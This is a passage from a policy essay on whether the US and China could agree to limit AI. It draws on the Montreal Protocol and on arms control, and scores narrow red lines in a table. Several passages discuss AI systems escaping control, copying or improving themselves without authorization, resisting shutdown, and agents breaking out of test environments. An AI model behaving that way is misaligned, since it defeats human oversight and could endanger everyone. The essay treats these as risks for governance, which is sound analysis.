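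Payments would do less to secure an AI agreement, because the two countries that matter most are both rich and both want the same prize. In the illustration with a 3 percent risk, a state gains $14.5 trillion by racing while its rival holds back. Removing that incentive would take a payment to each state of at least that amount, which is about half a year of American output. Orszag and Dinan describe another problem with transfers in climate policy. Giving China valuable emission permits would make a treaty more attractive to China but less attractive to the United States, which would be paying for them.

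Sharing the benefits of AI reduces both what a state can win by racing and what it can lose by holding back. If an agreement on sharing cut both amounts from $30 trillion to $10 trillion, racing alone at a 3 percent risk would change from a gain of $14.5 trillion to a loss of $5.5 trillion. The prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game even if no state changed its estimate of the danger. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues also imply that if the winner's advantage falls by 30 percent, equal rivals should pause together once a catastrophe is 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times.

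The difficulty is that the winner would have to keep its promise after winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that the race is closer to an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma, but doubts that commitments can change the payoffs much, because no realistic promise could match the stakes when a state thinks its survival is at risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a game in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and tries to convince a rival that it won't exploit that advantage, because the rival might otherwise attack first. The signals the leading state has already sent partly determine how much it could gain by breaking its word, so a useful signal is one that reduces that gain.

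Sharing that starts early is easier to believe than a promise to share after winning the race. Two governments could give each other's hospitals, laboratories and companies access to new models as they appeared. Either could withdraw that access if the other began to race, so both would have a continuing benefit to lose. But access to a rival's medical or scientific models would reassure a government only about prosperity. A government that mainly feared conquest would still want to know what its rival was withholding.

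## Military and strategic value

A government that fears conquest judges a treaty partly by what its rival gains. Political scientists call what a state gains from an agreement its absolute gain, and what it gains compared with another state its relative gain. A state that cares about relative gains may reject a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit its rival more.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988. If a deal is worth V to a state and W to its rival, the state values it at

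V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose an AI treaty were worth 5 to Washington and 8 to Beijing. With k at 1, Washington would value it at 5 − 3 = 2 and sign. With k at 2, Washington would value it at 5 − 6 = −1 and refuse, giving up a gain of 5. A payment of 1.5 from Beijing would fix this by bringing both gains to 6.5. But governments can't split a military advantage the way they split money, because it exists only as a difference between them.

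The size of k depends on what the rival could do with its gain. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation when a state might convert them into military force worth using. European governments worried that CFC limits would help DuPont, but they did not worry that the United States, an ally, would use the profits against them militarily.

### What armies did with ozone chemicals

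The chemicals restricted by the ozone treaty had military uses, although people sometimes explain the treaty's success by saying they had none. Halon-1301 puts out a fire by interrupting the chemical chain reaction in the flame. It works at a concentration of about 5 percent, which people can breathe for a short time, so it could be released into a tank's crew compartment to put out a fuel fire in a fraction of a second. Aircraft carried halons for engine fires, and warships carried them for fires in machinery rooms. Suppliers used CFC-113 to clean the circuit boards in missiles and radars, and American military specifications effectively required them to use it.

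The parties nevertheless ended halon production before CFC production. In 1992 they agreed that developed countries would stop producing halon by the start of 1994. A country could ask for an exemption for a use that had no acceptable alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. But in 1993 the parties decided that they needed no new halon for 1994, because owners could recycle what was already in cylinders. Companies and governments set up halon banks, and the Pentagon built its own reserve. Armies also found that they lost more halon to tests, training and leaks than they used on fires, so they could make a stock last by changing how they tested.

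The Pentagon worked with manufacturers to test alternatives to CFC-113 for cleaning and rewrote its specifications. Russia's aerospace industry took longer to switch, and the parties to the Protocol gave it exemptions until the mid-2010s.

The treaty stopped production but let armies keep their existing equipment and stocks. It also helped that no state could gain a military advantage over another by making more of these chemicals. Once a tank's fire-suppression system worked, more halon added nothing, and the other side's tanks used similar systems.

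AI differs from halon on both points. There is no known level of capability beyond which a better model stops being more useful to an army. Halon stored in 1993 still puts out fires, but a two-year-old model is much less capable than a new one, so a stockpile of models would not reassure a general whose rival was still training new ones.

### How Washington and Beijing treat AI

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve American military preeminence. In September 2026, Trump called fears of human extinction a "hoax" and said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the country itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). He also said the United States must not lose the AI race to China.

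China's public statements are milder. Three days after the American plan came out, Beijing published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. But China had already forecast "intelligent warfare" in its 2019 defense white paper, and its decisions about chips suggest that it cares about the race. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under license is the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in presenting export controls as a success. Still, a government that passes up better chips to avoid depending on a rival probably regards chips as strategic.

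Armies use AI to sort satellite images, suggest targets and steer drones when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Norms against such uses are weak, partly because governments apply them selectively. Chesterman notes that many governments feared autonomous weapons would become normal, but quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathized with its cause.

Cyberattack may matter more, because it needs no new hardware. Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models. Each side would then see its own lead as protection and the other's as a threat. No inspection could settle which view was right, because the same models can be used for both attack and defense.

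The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how one government reacted to limits on its use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

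I would not infer much about treaties from this. A limit in a supplier's contract binds only the American military, while a treaty would also bind China's, and the Pentagon may object mainly to a company setting the limit. In a conversation with Xi Jinping two months after the ruling, Trump accepted a principle about military AI that partly overlaps with one of Anthropic's conditions.

### What the two governments have agreed

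In September 2026, Xi paid a state visit to Washington, days after Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. According to a White House fact sheet described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

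Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the channel in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence. The difference could matter later, because if officials use "super intelligence" for a chatbot, they will need another word for the systems that a ban on superintelligence is supposed to prevent.

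Nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly before an emergency happens. That seems right to me, because if their first call were about an escaped agent, the official who received it would have to decide within hours whether to believe it.

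Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China had to cooperate on risk while they competed. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue planned for Shenzhen would include sharing methods for testing models. Experience with nuclear safety suggests that this will be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons from nuclear history, including Jeffrey Ding's work on American help with Soviet, Russian and Chinese nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing a good test for hacking ability carries the same risk, because it reveals which attacks the testers know about.

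Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." This principle is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi accepted in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi only called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

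"Involved" and "major" can both be read loosely. An officer who approves a list of two hundred targets in ten minutes, or three seconds for each, is involved in the decision. A drone that chooses one truck to attack may not count as a major operation. Outsiders also cannot see whether a person or a program gave an order. The understanding could still survive if neither leader wants to lose control of a war to software, since each would then keep to it out of self-interest.

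Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a test of the détente. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

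### Whether a lead would be decisive

Relative gains would matter most if being first in AI brought lasting dominance. Some argue it would, because AI that can do AI research speeds up its own improvement, so the leader's advantage would grow. The leader would then use its AI to find weapons, cyberattacks or defenses that cancel out the rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent. By the time the rival caught up with today's AI, it would be unable to resist.

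If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal 70 months of research at the present pace. Turning the results into military power is slower. Suppose a new weapon takes five years, two for research and three for building and testing. Tenfold faster research would cut this to 3.2 years (0.2 + 3), more than five times as long as the lead.

People who expect a decisive lead can answer that robots would speed up the factories too, and that a cyberattack needs no factory. The dispute is largely about how much military power depends on software. A state would need great confidence in a purely digital attack before using it against a nuclear power, because a single submarine that the attack failed to disable could destroy the attacker's cities.

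The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a much longer lead than any AI company has now, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building a bomb. This is only one case, and the early American arsenal was small, but it suggests that a state may be unwilling or unable to exploit even a large advantage. Espionage can also shorten a lead. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and concludes from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind however secretive the leader was.

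Ding makes a more general objection in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have shifted power between countries over decades, and the countries that gained most were those that spread the technology through their whole economy, not always those that invented it. Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology fits this. If they are right, a country that paused for a year or two would lose little military power. But people had to install these earlier technologies and learn to use them, and an AI system that could do both itself might spread much faster.

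A state that believed advanced AI would give its rival a decisive lead might act before anyone knew whether that was true. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that Hatz reviews, adapts the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. Each side would know that the other could sabotage its data centers, so neither would try to dominate through superintelligence. Another group, led by Seth Baum, proposes almost the reverse, using threats of retaliation to protect each side's AI infrastructure so that rival AI powers could coexist. If states took up both ideas, they would be threatening both to attack data centers and to punish such attacks. A crisis could easily begin if one government thought it was enforcing a limit while the other thought it was under attack.

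Given these arguments, I doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but I am much less sure about a lead of several years. A treaty's prospects, however, depend more on what governments believe than on whether they are right. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins everything would make k very large even if Ding's history is correct.

### What arms control can tell us

Military value doesn't rule out agreement, as the START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention show. The table shows which limits held and which broke. It draws mostly on Wasil and colleagues but adds the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

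| Agreement | What held | What broke | How members checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| START treaties | Large cuts in American and Soviet, later Russian, long-range nuclear weapons | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended New START in 2023; it expired in 2026 | Inspections, satellites, exchange of data |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most members never built a bomb | Iran's secret program; North Korea left and tested one | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
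| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, the last in 2023 | Syria used chemical weapons | Routine inspections; a right to challenge inspections that no member has used |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members gave up open programs | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret one | No formal inspections |
| ABM Treaty of 1972 | Both sides kept missile defenses very small for 30 years | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar; the United States withdrew in 2002 | Mainly satellites |

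Verification affected how countries responded to breaches, even when it did not prevent them. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear program in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, which led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 agreement limiting the program. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, so good inspections do not guarantee that the other side will stay.

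Concern for commercial secrets has also weakened arms control. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the biological weapons treaty partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI companies have at least as much proprietary information to protect as drug companies, and their government regards some of it as a national asset.

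The START treaties support the case for an AI treaty less than they seem to, because they limited weapons that both sides already had in excess. If only a tenth of a country's warheads would survive a surprise attack, New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would leave it with 155. A limit of 1,000 would leave 100, which is still enough to destroy any enemy's major cities. The last few hundred warheads therefore had almost no military value, even though nuclear weapons as a whole had enormous value. The same was true, on a much smaller scale, of the halon in military tanks.

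A limit on frontier AI would have to stop states from taking the next step, which is the one they value. The ABM Treaty is a closer precedent. A working missile defense might have let one side attack without fear of retaliation, so each side gave up that chance in return for the other doing the same. The treaty lasted three decades with no inspectors on the ground. But the interceptors of the time worked badly, which made them easier to give up, and the United States withdrew once it wanted defenses against smaller countries.

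Timing also mattered for nuclear agreements. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz cites a RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, which concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux doubts that the major powers will reach a comparable AI agreement until they share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

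A freeze on AI today would fall between those two cases. It would preserve an American lead of perhaps seven months, a far smaller advantage than a monopoly on the bomb. China might accept that, particularly if it expected American chips to widen the gap without a freeze. China would have much better reason to compare a treaty to the Baruch Plan if the treaty also barred it from making advanced chips while Taiwan and South Korea went on making them for America's allies.

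An AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would suit the United States and China better than a Montreal-style agreement, because it would let them keep frontier models while stopping everyone else from building them. It might reduce misuse, but it would not limit the race between them, and other countries would resent it for the same reasons that many resent the nuclear treaty.

Export controls are a further, discouraging precedent. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use technology by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists by itself. A list of restricted AI chips would need updating every year or so, and under the same consensus rule a single member could block those updates.

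### If nobody could control it

If governments accepted Scher's argument that superintelligence would kill its builders too, they would no longer have a military motive to build it, because a state gains no advantage over its rival if both are destroyed.

To agree to limits on superintelligence, governments would have to believe that even a system built by their own best people would escape their control. Believing that AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough. A leader who thinks control is difficult but possible may conclude that the more careful country should build it first, and most leaders think theirs is the more careful country.

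Trump clearly does not hold the specific belief. His administration may be less united. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes a quiet split over whether to rein AI in, and Bessent talks about how autonomous AI "should" be allowed to be, as if that were for governments to decide. There is more alarm outside the administration. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some American lawmakers and laboratory staff, along with the EU, called for limits in the same week that Trump dismissed the danger.

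In calling for AI to stay under human control, Xi takes the risk more seriously than Trump does, but he also assumes that such control is possible. Neither leader has said publicly that a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it. Chinese officials debate less in public than American ones, so outsiders have little evidence of what they think in private.

Even a government that believed a sufficiently advanced model would be uncontrollable might keep racing for a while. Every model before that one would still have military uses, and nobody knows how many steps away the uncontrollable one is. Governments would be tempted to stop just before reaching it, and two rivals could have very different estimates of when that would be.

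A treaty would be easy if both Washington and Beijing believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, but war could become more likely if only one of them did. Suppose Beijing came to believe this while Washington still thought it could control a superintelligence. Beijing would have no reason to build its own, but it would have a strong reason to stop the American project, by sabotage if diplomacy failed.

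Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions have needed a crisis, as the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AI disaster might convince the American and Chinese governments at once, but people who fear superintelligence can't assume they would survive it. Smaller incidents could help convince both governments if they trusted the same account of what happened. The new channel could help with this if it carried technical evidence as well as warnings. If Chinese engineers could examine the records of an American agent that broke out of its test environment, and American engineers could do the same for a Chinese one, each side would have less reason to dismiss the other's alarm as a trick to slow it down.

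## Narrow AI restrictions that come closer to the ozone conditions

The United States and China disagree about superintelligence, but they could still accept narrow restrictions, which limit one capability, use or input rather than AI progress in general. The Montreal Protocol was also narrow, since it restricted eight chemicals and left companies free to make others.

### The proposed red lines

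The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* offers a long list of candidates. By 2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai had signed as an organization. The campaign's examples fall into two groups:

- **Uses that people must avoid**, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or generating sexual images of children.
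- **Behaviors that a system must never show**, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorization, or continuing to run when people try to shut it down.

A government can enforce a ban on a use of AI by punishing the user, but developers have to build a ban on a behavior into the system, because it must hold even when the user asks for that behavior. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, argues that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will never cross a red line. It also says that developers of today's language models probably cannot do this. A behavioral red line that required such proof would therefore keep most current models off the market, so it would no longer be a narrow restriction.

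The campaign wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they look set to miss that deadline. In *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Volker Türk was still asking for red lines in September. In late November, Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries another year to develop a framework for managing AI's risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

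The campaign's organizers are more encouraged by their own workshops. They held six in five countries, and the same six areas came up each time, from loss of control to children's safety. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already favor having them, and agreeing on a list of topics is much easier than agreeing on the wording of a ban.

### Human control of nuclear launches

The United States and China already agree on one red line. In November 2024 they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a similar policy, which the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) also mentions. The resolution demanded human control over all nuclear command and communications systems.

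The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. A United Nations summary of the committee stage lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school. A government could withhold support without wanting machines to launch its missiles, because the text covers much more than the launch decision. It also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position that nuclear powers have their own reasons to resist.

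American law is moving in the same direction as the 2024 statement. The defense act for 2025 requires human judgment over the use of nuclear weapons but allows AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision. A bill published by Senator Slotkin's office (2026) would go further by barring the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In June the Senate's draft defense bill included essentially the same ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Slotkin voted against the defense bill in committee but praised its limits on AI in her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026).

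A requirement that humans make nuclear launch decisions meets several of the ozone conditions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, officers can already do the job the software would do, and a government that keeps humans in charge of its own launches is safer whatever its rivals do. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might still want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this purpose, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

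A restriction on using AI to make launch decisions clearly fails the verification condition, because no state will let a rival examine its launch software, and satellites can't show whether a human or an AI made a decision.

The rule that a person must decide also covers only the last step. Suppose officers who study the raw radar data wrongly accept one false alarm in 1,000, while officers who read a confident AI summary accept one in 100. The second group is ten times as likely to launch by mistake, yet both groups obey the rule. In July 2026, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Such a treaty would address the problem with AI summaries, but negotiators would have to define "reckless".

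### Tools that make sexual images without consent

Almost every government says it wants to stop sexual images of children. A UN protocol from 2000, ratified by both the United States and China, already requires its parties to outlaw such images, however they are made. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 also covers intimate images shared without consent, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

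National laws are more specific. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In 2025, the British government proposed criminalizing AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children.

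Illegal images are easier to define than illegal tools. The same image generator can make a birthday card or an illegal picture, so prosecutors have to show what a tool's maker designed it to do. For pictures of adults, the crime also depends on consent, which the picture doesn't show.

The larger problem is the number of producers, because image generators with downloadable weights run on home computers and people can train them further on whatever pictures they like. A ban can still reach app stores, payment companies and large platforms, where most casual users find these tools. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had it make sexualized images of real people. The governments could act quickly because the images were circulating in public.

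A ban barely affects legitimate users and has no military implications. Each country also protects its own residents by enforcing it, whether or not others do the same. That makes a ban easy to agree on, but it also means a treaty would add less than the ozone treaty did. American skin cancer rates depended on what European factories produced, whereas a country can do much to suppress these images with its own police and courts. A treaty would mainly help countries share evidence and act against servers abroad.

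### Dangerous biological data and DNA orders

A person who wanted to use AI to make a dangerous virus would need materials as well as instructions. Many companies that sell custom-made DNA compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is, and a rule could require every supplier to do this. A second rule could restrict access to the most dangerous biological data, such as results showing which mutations help a virus spread, so that developers could not freely train models on it.

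Much of the screening is voluntary. Large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009, and its members are often said to hold about 80 percent of the market. The US government tied research funding to the use of suppliers that screen, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise those rules and make them enforceable. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. Controls on data are at an earlier stage. Some biologists have proposed tiers of data access modeled on laboratory safety levels, and a few developers have excluded data on dangerous viruses from training.

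The general aim has wide support. The red lines campaign calls for a ban on deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. It says the body enforcing the chemical weapons treaty began listing AI's possible misuses in March 2026. Researchers who doubt that AI will escape human control can still favor DNA screening, because it would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

A list of dangerous DNA sequences closely resembles the ozone treaty's list of chemicals, but AI makes it easier to evade. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Existing screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. A chemical producer had to develop and sell a new chemical to evade the ozone list, while a person with the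 right software can generate thousands of new sequences.

Partial coverage also helps less with DNA screening than it did with CFCs. If countries with 80 percent of CFC production had stopped, they would have prevented roughly 80 percent of the emissions, at least until others expanded. But an attacker can still buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders, even if suppliers with 80 percent of the market do. Desktop machines that print DNA may eventually let attackers avoid suppliers altogether, unless manufacturers build screening into them.

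Screening therefore needs nearly universal participation, which may be achievable because screening is cheap. Inspectors can test a supplier by placing a disguised order for a harmless fragment of a listed sequence. They have no similar way to find every private copy of a dataset, so the rule on DNA orders fits the ozone conditions better than the rule on data.

### A cap on the largest training runs

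A cap on the size of training runs is only partly a narrow restriction. It limits only compute, but most frontier progress has relied on compute. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law use compute thresholds to determine which developers have extra duties, but neither limits the size of a run. The California law requires developers to publish safety information if they use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

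Supporters of a cap include PauseAI and MIRI. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one fifth of the 5 × 10²⁴ they estimate for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. They acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful abilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They think it is worth these losses because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and regulators in industries such as nuclear power impose strict safety measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

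A higher cap would meet more of the ozone conditions. A training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100 chips and 400 megawatts of power. Only a few companies could assemble that much, and other governments would probably notice. A cap at that level would also cost today's developers little. But Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the cap would not have stopped them. A lower cap would cover more of the danger, but it would also be more expensive, harder to check and harder for governments to accept.

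A cap most clearly fails to meet the conditions on cost and military value. Unlike the nuclear rule, it would require each government to give up something it wants. But it could reduce several dangers at once. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help with misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states, so people who aren't worried about losing control of AI might still support one.

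### Self-improvement without human direction

Forbidding AI systems to improve themselves without human direction would be a narrower way to reduce the risk of losing control than limiting the size of models. Senior American and Chinese scientists called for something close to this in Beijing in 2024, according to the red lines campaign. The Nobel laureates' 2026 declaration has a different version, under which nobody should start fully automated self-improvement unless they can monitor the system and, if necessary, stop it.

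These two versions forbid different things. The campaign's version requires "explicit human authorization", which a manager could give once for a year of automated research. The laureates' version would forbid that research if nobody could follow what the system was doing, but would allow self-improvement that no person directed, as long as the controls worked.

The OECD post suggests defining a red line by describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then narrowing the gap between them. Self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking", according to the post, because copying involves identifiable actions. Self-improvement is harder to define than copying. A programmer who asks an AI system to fix one bug in its own training code is clearly directing it, while a system that designs, trains and installs its successor overnight is clearly acting alone. Much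 of a company's AI research could soon fall between these two cases, with the model proposing hundreds of experiments and a person approving them as a batch.

A minimum review time would be more precise, because a company and its regulator could agree on whether the required time had passed. Suppose it takes 20 weeks to develop an improved model, including two weeks of human review. If AI reduced the other 18 weeks to almost nothing, each round would still take two weeks, so progress could be at most ten times faster. Requiring four weeks of review would limit the speedup to a factor of five. Reviewers would still have to understand what they were approving.

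No major government had made such a rule binding by late 2026. Some companies have promised to restrict development if their models develop certain dangerous abilities, but they can change those promises. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because the same chips run the same experiments whether a person or a model designed them. The faster AI can improve itself, the more a company or an army gains by cheating.

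### How the five restrictions compare

Each restriction in the table gets one point for each condition it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. On this scale, CFCs in 1987 would score 7. They would lose half a point because substitutes were ready for only some uses, and another half because scientists disagreed about the size of the harm.

| Condition | Human control of nuclear launches | Ban on sexual-image tools | Limits on biological data and DNA orders | Cap on the largest runs | No self-improvement without human direction |
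|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definition | Partly: covers the order, not AI advice | Partly: images are clearer than tools | Partly: lists miss redesigned sequences | Partly: exact, but tracks danger less each year | No: direction is a matter of degree |
| Few producers | Yes: nine states | No: home computers are enough | Partly: few large suppliers, but desktop machines exist | Yes, while chips are scarce | Yes: a few leading developers |
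| Safe substitutes | Yes: officers | Yes: image tools with safeguards | Yes: screened orders | Partly: existing models | Partly: research led by people |
| Signals others can check | No | Partly: images and apps appear in public | Partly: test orders | Partly: sites are visible, their use is not | No |
| Agreement on the harm | Yes | Yes | Partly: experts dispute what AI adds | Partly: possible, but how likely? | Partly: the same dispute |
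| Time to undo damage | No | Partly: rules can improve, victims may not recover | No | No | No |
| Low cost, and a gain from acting alone | Yes | Yes | Partly: cheap, but attackers can buy abroad | No | No |
| Little military value | Partly: automatic retaliation | Yes | Partly: secret weapons programs | No | No |
| **Score out of 8** | **5** | **5.5** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| Main danger it addresses | Accidental nuclear war | Abuse of individuals | Engineered pandemics | Loss of control, some misuse | Loss of control |

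Equal weights are crude, and a reader who thinks verification is essential would put the nuclear rule lower. But most reasonable changes to the weights would leave the same restrictions at the top and bottom. The ban on sexual-image tools has the highest score and would prevent serious harm to many people, but it would not prevent catastrophes. The nuclear rule would close one route to a disaster that governments already want to avoid. The two restrictions meant to prevent loss of control of AI have the lowest scores, mainly because they would stop companies and governments from doing what they most want to do.

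DNA screening is the best compromise of the five. It is cheap, the case for it doesn't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence, and it could prevent a disaster that kills millions. It would not stop a superintelligence that had escaped control from using other means.

### Whether starting narrow leads anywhere

Supporters of narrow restrictions can point out that the ozone treaty also started small, with eight chemicals and partial cuts. Governments that enforce one AI rule together might likewise learn to trust each other, build institutions and then take on harder problems.

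Narrow AI restrictions would prepare governments less well for broader ones than the early ozone controls did, because each later step of the ozone treaty tightened control of the same kind of thing. Going from a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out changed only the size of the cut. The same companies reported the same kinds of figures to the same officials, and the expert panels studied the next set of chemicals in much the same way. Even the HFC amendment, which addressed a different harm, covered many of the same companies and products, such as refrigerators. Under a ban on sexual-image tools, prosecutors and content moderators would gain experience, but they would be little help in counting the chips used for advanced AI. Governments that required screening of DNA orders would learn how to supervise suppliers, but not the suppliers that advanced AI depends on.

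The 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans is a closer parallel to these restrictions because it forbade only one use. Growth in other uses soon made up for most of the decline in sprays, but the ban gave American producers a reason to want international rules. A narrow AI rule might likewise lead companies to lobby for a treaty if it imposed costs on them. But the rules that best fit the ozone conditions impose almost no costs, so they are unlikely to have this effect.

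Starting with a narrow restriction could also provoke resistance. In 2025, the United States opposed a companion UN resolution on military AI because it risked starting down "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this opposition to Trump's aim of winning the AI race. If supporters present a modest rule as the first step toward a much stricter one, a government that opposes the stricter rule has a reason to reject both.

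Narrow rules can still be worth pursuing, because governments can pursue more than one agreement. Suppose a strict cap on training runs would remove 60 percent of the risk of an AI catastrophe but has only a 10 percent chance of adoption. Pursuing it alone removes 6 percent of the risk on average. Suppose the nuclear rule would remove another 3 percent of the risk and has an 80 percent chance of adoption, which adds 2.4 percent on average. Pursuing both is then better unless the nuclear rule reduces the cap's chance of adoption from 10 percent to below 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but a narrow rule would have to make the cap considerably less likely before it did more harm than good. That could happen if leaders used the rule as proof that they had dealt with AI.

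A first step like the ozone treaty's would have broad coverage and mild requirements. Governments could register large clusters of chips, report the biggest training runs and cap the size of training runs well above current levels, with a procedure for lowering the cap. Later steps could use the same registers and inspectors. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages, for similar reasons. But because training keeps getting more efficient, the cap would have to fall quickly just to keep ruling out the same models.

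A mild cap would also be harder to agree on as a first step than the nuclear rule, because everyone would understand its purpose. At the September summit in Washington, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as unaffected by competition between the two countries, AsiaOne reports. That separation made the understanding easier to reach, but also less likely to grow into a limit on the competition itself.
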